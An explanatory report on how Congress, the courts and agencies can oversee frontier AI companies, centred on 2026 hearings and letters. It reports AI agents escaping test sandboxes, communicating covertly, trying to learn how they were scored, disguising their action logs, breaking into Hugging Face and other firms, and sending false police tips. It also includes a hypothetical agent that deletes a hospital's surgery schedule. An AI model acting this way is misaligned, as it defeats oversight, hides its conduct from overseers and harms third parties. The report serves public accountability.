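# Congress, the courts and frontier AI in the United States

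## What powers do Congress and the courts have over AI companies?

Congress writes federal law and investigates matters on which it might legislate. American courts settle disputes, including those over injuries, contracts, copyright and the limits of government power. Both have authority over the companies that build artificial intelligence, though neither supervises the technology day to day. These companies include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but Republicans keep control until the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president.

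No comprehensive federal statute governs frontier models, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements instead. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any mandatory or licensing scheme, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The signatories promised four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory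 requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Deadlines followed on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

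### How a bill becomes law

Congress would have to pass a statute to turn promises like these into legal duties. Any member can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee with authority over its subject, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and whether the committee meets to amend and vote on it. The ranking member, who is the minority's senior member on the committee, doesn't have that power. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to bring a bill to the floor over a chair's resistance, though few petitions succeed.

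The House and Senate both pass bills by simple majority, but Senate rules let senators debate almost without limit, and ending debate takes 60 votes. A contested bill therefore needs the support of 60 senators. Budget bills that follow a special procedure called reconciliation need only a simple majority, but they must stick to taxes and spending. Uncontroversial bills can pass by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can prevent this by objecting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Sponsors who cannot get floor time often try to attach their text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

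Both chambers must approve the same text before it reaches the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. So the Democratic majorities of 2027 can schedule any AI bill they like, but they cannot enact one against Trump's wishes without a good number of Republican votes. A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Every bill pending in December 2026 will expire this way on January 3 unless enacted first.

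### What Congress may investigate

A committee chair can open an investigation without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. The Constitution does not mention the power to investigate, but in a line of cases the Supreme Court has inferred it from Congress's power to legislate. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) covers these cases at length.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the Senate can compel a private person to give testimony it needs for legislating. The case came out of the Teapot Dome corruption scandal. A Senate committee wanted to know why the Attorney General, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute certain people, and it summoned his brother Mally, a private citizen, who did not come. A lower court sided with Mally because it thought the senators were really putting the Attorney General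 on trial. The Supreme Court instead presumed that they had a legislative aim, because the running of the Justice Department was a subject "on which legislation could be had".

The limits on Congress's power to investigate are clearer in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a labour organiser, refused to tell a House committee about people he believed had left the Communist movement, and a court convicted him of contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the committee had not explained how its questions related to the subject of the inquiry. The Court wrote that Congress has no general authority to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure.

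*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House committees' subpoenas to Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. Subpoenas are legally binding orders to hand over documents or to testify. According to the Supreme Court's (2020) summary of the case, the lower courts had upheld the subpoena to the accountants as relevant to reforming financial disclosure by presidents. The justices sent the dispute back for closer review because a demand for a president's papers sets one branch of government against another. An AI company does not have that protection, but it can rely on the general rule for congressional subpoenas. *SCOTUS on Congressional Subpoenas*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that a subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, and that law enforcement is not one.

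These limits give a frontier developer little protection. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so it could legislate on nearly everything such a company does with its models, and a committee can investigate without having a bill in mind. The stronger objections are narrow, such as that a question is irrelevant to the inquiry or that the committee has gone beyond its assigned subject. Individual employees can also refuse to incriminate themselves under the Fifth Amendment, but a corporation cannot.

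### From a letter to contempt

Most congressional investigations begin with a letter and never involve a subpoena. Staff ask for documents, briefings and transcribed interviews, in which committee lawyers question a willing witness and a stenographer records the answers. Companies usually cooperate. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo 2026) cites a House inquiry into drug prices that gathered 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena. Cooperation still carries risk, because lying to congressional investigators is a crime even in a voluntary interview.

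If a company refuses, the committee can subpoena documents or testimony at a hearing. If it has the authority, it can also subpoena a witness for a deposition, which is a private interview under oath. Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. The Congressional Research Service found that in the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let a chair act without the ranking member's consent. On other Senate committees, a chair who lacks that consent generally needs a committee vote. The company generally cannot go to court to block a subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to enforce the subpoena, and then raise its objections. Courts are more open to an early challenge when the committee subpoenas the records from a third party, so a subpoena to a developer's outside auditor could reach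 a judge sooner than one to the developer.

Congress enforces its subpoenas through contempt, which is the weak part of the system. For criminal contempt, the full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington, who works for the president. The offence carries up to a year in jail. But the executive branch maintains that prosecutors may decline such cases, so a Democratic House would depend on the Trump administration to prosecute an AI executive. The alternative is a civil suit for a court order. The Senate has a statute for such suits, and its main exception, for claims of governmental privilege, would not help a private company. Each chamber also has an old power to arrest people who defy it, last used in the 1930s. Full contempt votes are rare, and Rapallo cites 23 in the two chambers between 1980 and 2022.

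Members of the minority can send the same letters and call for a vote on a subpoena, but they will lose the vote unless some of the majority join them. Rapallo describes this as a political obstacle, not a constitutional one. A chair's letter has no more legal force than a ranking member's, and the recipient may ignore either, but a chair is better placed to follow up with a subpoena. Control of the committees changes on January 3. Before the election, some Democrats sent companies letters asking them to preserve documents. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised that such letters may have had no legal effect at the time, but that a company that ignored them could face trouble once the senders became chairs. The firm also warned clients that no neutral party settles disputes over scope, deadlines and confidentiality, which go to the committee's staff and, in the end, its chair. An article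 in the National Law Review on the new majorities lists AI safety among their likely priorities and predicts that investigators will turn to private companies if the administration stonewalls.

### What a court can decide

A federal court can act only when someone with standing brings a real dispute. To have standing, a person must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Judges therefore cannot open an inquiry because a technology worries them, or write general rules for AI. In deciding a case, however, they can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution or set aside an agency's unlawful act.

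State courts hear most lawsuits over injuries, contracts and consumer protection, and decide them under state law. Federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law, such as copyright cases, and cases between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. In the second kind of case, they apply state law, and each state's highest court has the final say on what that state's law means. A federal judge deciding whether an AI product was defective therefore often has to predict how the state's highest court would rule.

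A plaintiff can ask for damages, which are money for harm already done, or for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Injunctions are harder to get because the plaintiff must usually show that money would not be an adequate remedy, but they can impose restrictions that damages cannot. For example, Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

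Court rulings differ greatly in what they settle and whom they bind, but news reports often describe any ruling against a company as a defeat.

| Event in a lawsuit | What it settles | Weight beyond the case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge denies a motion to dismiss | The claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true; no one has proved them | Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive |
| Judge grants a motion to dismiss | The claims fail even on the plaintiff's own account, though the plaintiff may often amend or appeal | Persuasive only |
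| Judge grants a preliminary injunction | The plaintiff will probably win and needs protection in the meantime | Persuasive only; the order is temporary |
| Judge grants summary judgment | The undisputed facts entitle one side to win without a trial | Persuasive only |
| Jury reaches a verdict | The facts and, usually, the sum of damages | No precedent, but lawyers use it to price similar claims |
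| The parties settle | Whatever they agree, usually with no admission of fault | None |
| Appeals court publishes a decision | Whether the trial judge got the law right | Binds the lower courts in its circuit or state |
| US Supreme Court decides | The meaning of federal law | Binds every American court on that point |

Discovery takes place between the motion to dismiss and the trial, and requires each side to give the other relevant documents and testimony. For an AI company, this can be the most damaging consequence of losing an early motion, since internal messages and safety tests may become public regardless of how the jury later views them.

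### One accident, two routes

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent is updating delivery records for a trucking firm in Ohio. The agent is a program that uses a model, made by a California developer, to carry out tasks on its own. It comes across a locked server at an Ohio hospital, finds a password in an old file, logs in and deletes the surgery schedule. The hospital cancels three days of surgeries and loses $4 million, and one patient gets worse while waiting.

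The hospital and the patient can sue immediately, but a Texas hospital that only fears a similar break-in probably cannot. If the Ohio hospital sues only the developer, the developer can move the case to federal court because the two are from different states. If the hospital also sues the trucking firm, which is another Ohio company, the case will normally stay in state court. The developer then moves to dismiss, perhaps arguing that it owed no duty to a hospital with which it had no contract, and the judge may take most of a year to rule. If the judge lets the case continue, the hospital's lawyers get the agent's logs and the developer's test results. They might also cite the White House accord, whose signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as evidence of what a careful developer does, though a jury could reject that argument. A verdict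 might come in 2029 and an appeal a year later, but a settlement is more likely than either. A win or a settlement would bring the hospital money. To get an injunction, it would have to show that another break-in is likely, which a developer that had already fixed the fault would dispute.

Congress can act sooner, since any member can write to the developer the next morning. Until January 3, only a Republican chair can readily back such a letter with a subpoena; after that, a Democratic chair can. A committee might get the logs months before the hospital's lawyers do, and publishing them may help the lawsuit. But no committee can award the hospital damages or find the developer liable. If members think the law is inadequate, they can draft a bill requiring developers to test agents for break-ins. The bill would then need committee approval, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.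 It would ordinarily cover only later accidents, and the Constitution forbids Congress to pass a law that punishes the developer by name.

Congress can change the law that applies to a case already in court, sometimes to the plaintiff's disadvantage. In 2005 it passed a statute that shielded gun makers from many suits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss any such suits already pending.

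## What have congressional hearings and investigations of AI companies achieved?

Congress began publicly questioning the makers of frontier models in 2023. Its committees have relied mostly on invitations and letters, and their record is most complete where witnesses wanted to talk.

### The hearings from 2023 to June 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, testified with him. Altman asked for regulation, including safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Montgomery opposed a new agency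 and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. The mood was friendly enough that one senator asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law, but Congress never enacted it.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" the same autumn, where senators heard from Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and many others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could watch and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They had asked Schumer for open meetings in June 2023, before the forums began. The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion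 on AI and its safeguards, but Congress has done little to act on it, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy is partly why the AI bills of the period failed, because the public never heard the case for them. That is harder to show, since Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and safety bills have stalled after open hearings too. The complaint about the missing record is stronger, because there is no transcript of what Altman told the forums, as there is of his testimony to the Judiciary subcommittee.

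Former employees were more forthcoming than serving executives. On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman, and from three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The witnesses wanted legal protection for staff who report dangers. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bipartisan whistleblower bill.

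Altman returned that month, on May 8, to testify to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The committee's chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could stay ahead of China, and much of it concerned chips, electricity and red tape. Altman now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. This may be compatible with his earlier position, since he had proposed licences only for the most capable models, but he no longer pressed for a licensing agency. Cruz followed up in September with a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

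On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley what they believed chatbots had done to their children. Matthew Raine's teenage son had died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia's after long exchanges with a Character.AI companion. A third parent, who testified anonymously, described her son's self-harm. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers the same day. Two days later Hawley demanded documents from Altman about the risks to young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). His subcommittee had been investigating Meta since August, and he now extended the inquiry to other chatbot makers, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

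Later hearings focused on security. On December 17, 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic and Royal Hansen of Google testified to two House Homeland Security subcommittees. According to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, the subject was a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. Anthropic had itself disclosed the campaign a month earlier.

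In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives and academics. Anthropic had just restricted its Mythos model to selected customers because of the model's hacking ability. The news agency AP reported that members spent much of the session voicing their own worries, from federal workers' use of chatbots to the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not expect AI to kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. Nothing clearly followed from the roundtable.

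A House Homeland Security subcommittee held another cybersecurity hearing on June 4. The witnesses came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the security company Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the opening statement, the chair raised both coding tools built on foreign models and agents that plan and act on their own across networks, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The law firm Pillsbury had the impression that policymakers were asking more practical questions, such as which systems a model can reach and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

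Nine days before that hearing, agents that OpenAI was testing had crossed the boundary meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody had escalated it. The subcommittee had no OpenAI witness to question, and Congress and the public learned of the problem in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

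On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately off, and the agents had escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during similar tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

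OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company, and METR published their assessment on August 26. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises the findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked independently found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. They appear to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Some agents also disguised the records of their actions, though METR found this only on a small scale.

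The assessment was narrow. The researchers looked mainly at the week of July 7 to 13, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. They did not review how OpenAI had investigated the affair or establish when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving. Members of Congress most wanted to know when OpenAI found out, because this bears on whether the company was negligent.

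### What the companies told Congress

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the House's progressive caucus, led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter and 22 signed the Anthropic letter, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Nineteen members also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to questions from the trade publication MeriTalk. As the minority, the Democrats could not summon either man themselves. In a separate bipartisan request, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing.

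The letter to OpenAI (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) asked the company to release its logs publicly and answer 23 questions by August 24. Many questions concerned the timeline. Others went beyond Hugging Face, asking how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted limits, and whether any model had left instructions for later models to find. One question concerned OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated a model a high cybersecurity risk but released it in February 2026 without certain safeguards that the framework prescribed. The company said the model could not work autonomously over long periods, but the members wrote that it had acknowledged that same month that it lacked robust tests for this ability.

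Anthropic replied on August 24, and OpenAI replied a week late, on August 31. Casar wrote back to both companies on September 2. In his letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open. Casar (2026) told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions. The table is based on his account of the two replies.

| What the members asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
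|---|---|---|
| Public release of the logs | Not released | Not released |
| Number of times in the past year that an internal model exceeded its limits | No figure | No figure |
| Earlier signs of trouble | Acknowledged activity in May and June, without describing or counting it | Dated its first incident to April; did not say whether anyone had seen unusual activity before July 23 |
| The instructions given to the models | Described in published reports but not released | Not fully answered |
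| Whether the company had found every incident | Left open | Did not confirm that the three were the only ones |
| Whether it would pursue self-improving AI before guardrails exist | No answer | No answer |

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI handed over some of the logs on August 31, but Casar wrote that OpenAI had failed to release them. His account is the better guide because he received the reply. The companies may have had good reason not to publish raw logs, which could show others how to repeat the attack or expose the victims' data, but they could still give the logs to a committee in confidence.

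According to Anthropic's reply, its first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the company started reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar inferred that Anthropic might never have caught the incidents on its own. One model had worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic maintained that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, but Casar pointed out that no outsider could check this claim without the logs.

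OpenAI's reply pointed mainly to material already public, including a conference presentation, the METR assessment and OpenAI's own long account of the incident, published on August 26. Congress cannot take much credit for that account, because on July 24, more than two weeks before Casar wrote, OpenAI had promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026).

More letters came on September 9. Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the outside assessment and why it had just released GPT-6 Astra, a model the company described as "less monitorable". He requested answers by September 24. Researchers had meanwhile found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently left by OpenAI agents that had used it to communicate for weeks, and suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June.

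Hawley's letter of the same day carried more weight because he chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He put 16 questions to OpenAI and asked for internal communications, source code, logs and its agreements with the outside assessors, all by October 1. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" about the unreleased model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that the assessors had been unable to query that model. He also called OpenAI reckless for continuing its tests when it knew that agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew, but according to Casar, the published reports show that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that testing continued both times.

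In a brief public response, an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It is unclear how much of Hawley's request OpenAI had met by October 1.

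### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The day before, AI executives had gone to the White House to sign the voluntary accord, and Johnson had appeared with them. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described the Speaker as promising "steady hands" but no legislation.

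The subcommittee therefore learned about OpenAI from outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. He said that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. They work so fast, and in such volume, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to watch them. Painter wanted developers and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators backed him, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

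Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, warned that if companies automate AI research, they will run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that attacked Hugging Face. People will then depend on explanations written by AI to understand what is going on, he said. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he presented as a personal forecast.

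The senators disagreed about the remedy. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their agents cause. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, warned that voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure, and Blumenthal pointed out that a company that is only "morally bound" can change its mind. Two Republicans, Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, stressed the need to keep up with China, according to MeriTalk. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

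In early October, OpenAI's chief strategist, Jason Kwon, appeared at an Australian parliamentary hearing and apologised for an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the country's health statistics agency in June. Deutschlandfunk's *OpenAI-Chefstratege entschuldigt sich vor australischem Parlament für KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the company had told the Australian government only in September, and by email. Kwon conceded that the attacks should not have happened and that OpenAI should have responded better. Hawley's subcommittee got no such admission under questioning because nobody from OpenAI attended its hearing.

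### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was also investigating. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to question senior executives of both companies and later send demands to third parties, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives by late October.

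Unlike a senator's letter, an FTC demand has legal force, and the agency can ask a federal court to make a company comply. The FTC therefore has a better chance of obtaining the logs that Casar and Hawley requested. But the public may not see them, since the agency generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates and may close a case without publishing what it found. The FTC is also asking a narrower legal question, whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. Such a case may have little to do with whether OpenAI should have stopped a dangerous test in June.

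The FTC is also closer to the White House than a committee under the opposition party would be. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump created in October. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for its executives' testimony seemed to confirm this. But it is too early to call the inquiry one-sided, because both companies received subpoenas and the FTC reportedly planned to question executives at both.

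States have also used compulsory powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in seeking information about the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. By mid-October, OpenAI had received subpoenas from a federal agency and a state, while Congress had publicly sent it only letters.

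### Are the hearings theatre?

Mother Jones argued that Hawley's investigation looked more like a mild concession to public anger than a path to regulation. The article disclosed that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of the evidence supports its view. Altman could decline to attend without apparent penalty. Casar's deadlines passed and he set new ones. Most AI regulation bills had not reached a committee vote.

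Congress also discovered little about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face reported the break-in, OpenAI and METR published the longest accounts, and outside researchers found the German website. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further incidents, including a false homicide tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to Philadelphia police. Pressure from Congress may have encouraged the companies to be open, but the FTC, state attorneys general and private litigants were pressing them at the same time, and nobody can separate the effects.

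The case for hearings is that they build a public record people can use later. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wanted an inquiry to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation, which takes more than one hearing. The public record now includes Saunders' account of OpenAI's security and Altman's differing statements on licensing. The exchange of letters was useful even where the companies did not answer. Before August 2026, an outsider would hardly have known to ask how many times OpenAI's internal models had exceeded their limits in a year. Outsiders now know that Casar asked and that OpenAI gave no figure. A chair drafting a subpoena could start from Casar's list of nine open matters.

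Hearings have worked well for people with something to disclose, such as former employees, bereaved parents and outside evaluators, but badly on companies that preferred to keep information to themselves. This is due more to committees' choices than to any lack of power. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent nearly 12 hours answering House members' questions under oath on December 1, when members of both parties wanted answers about AI chips reaching China. No committee had questioned Altman this way about the Hugging Face attack.

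### What changes on January 3

Hawley will lose his subcommittee when Democrats take over the committees, so his inquiry will need a Democratic chair to take it up. Casar, who has pressed the companies hardest in the House, is not expected to chair a committee. He sits on the Oversight Committee and will depend on its expected chair, Robert Garcia of California. Garcia's entire election-night statement was "Lawyer up", the National Law Review reports, but he did not single out AI.

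Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who expects to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, plans hearings on AI safety, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, all four produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI objected that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan has also advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety.

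Zoe Lofgren of California wants to chair the House Science Committee and says she will focus on "responsible regulations for AI". Jamie Raskin, the expected chair of the House Judiciary Committee, is hiring investigative lawyers, though his stated plans cover much besides AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not settled whether to create a new Senate committee to consolidate AI regulation.

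AI safety will have to compete with other subjects for investigators' time. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has named corruption as a major focus of the coming investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, and most of the promises it lists from the last week of November concern Nvidia.

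Hassan will be in the strongest position to get the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld, because her committee's current rules let the chair issue subpoenas alone and the Senate can sue a company that defies one.

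## Which AI laws has Congress passed, and why do safety bills stall?

Congress can question AI companies without passing a law, but it needs one to impose lasting duties on them. The AI laws it has passed fund research, direct federal agencies or penalize particular misuses. None of them sets requirements for how frontier developers test, secure or release models.

Few AI bills become law. Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 bills in Congress in 2023 that mentioned AI, up from 88 the year before, and only one passed. The count includes bills that barely concern AI, and most bills on any subject fail, so these figures alone don't show that Congress is especially resistant to AI safety.

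### What has become law

| Law | What it does | Who has new duties |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Coordinates federal AI research, sets up a White House office and an advisory committee, and orders a voluntary framework for managing AI risks | Federal agencies |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Requires agencies to list their uses of AI | Federal agencies |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2025 | Declares that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The military |
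| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them | Individuals and online platforms |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2026 | Sets up a Pentagon committee on the most advanced AI, including systems that could match human abilities | The military |
| Spending bills for fiscal 2026 | Fund AI measurement and testing | The Commerce Department |

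The first two laws also passed inside defence bills. In late 2026, members were trying to add limits on chip exports to the next defence bill. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the risk framework that Congress had ordered in 2020, which is voluntary for companies.

Spending bills matter too, because the government needs staff and computers to examine frontier models. For fiscal 2026, Trump proposed deep cuts to science agencies, and Congress largely refused. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) puts NIST's share of the spending package at $1.85 billion, about $392 million more than the year before. At least $55 million of NIST's share was for measuring AI systems. Up to $10 million could go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, which the administration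 renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act comes closest to regulating AI companies. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, according to The Western Journal's *AOC Brings Back AI Bill, And It's Actually Got Strong Bipartisan Support*. Websites must take an image down within 48 hours of a victim's request. This duty applies to the site that hosts the image, not to a company that only trained the model behind it. The bill's Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, later failed to agree on a frontier safety bill.

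### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not give victims a way to sue, but the DEFIANCE Act would. People depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes could claim damages from those who knowingly make or distribute them, and would have ten years to do so after discovering the violation or turning 18. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok chatbot had flooded the social network X with sexualised images of women and children. The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House did not pass it.

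The House still had not voted on the bill by mid-November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. The bill has 70 House co-sponsors, split evenly between the parties, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* (2026), and Speaker Mike Johnson said early in the year that he supported it. Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders did not want to give its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a victory before a possible presidential run. The leadership has not confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill*. The four sources spoke anonymously and want the bill passed, so their account is plausible but unproven.

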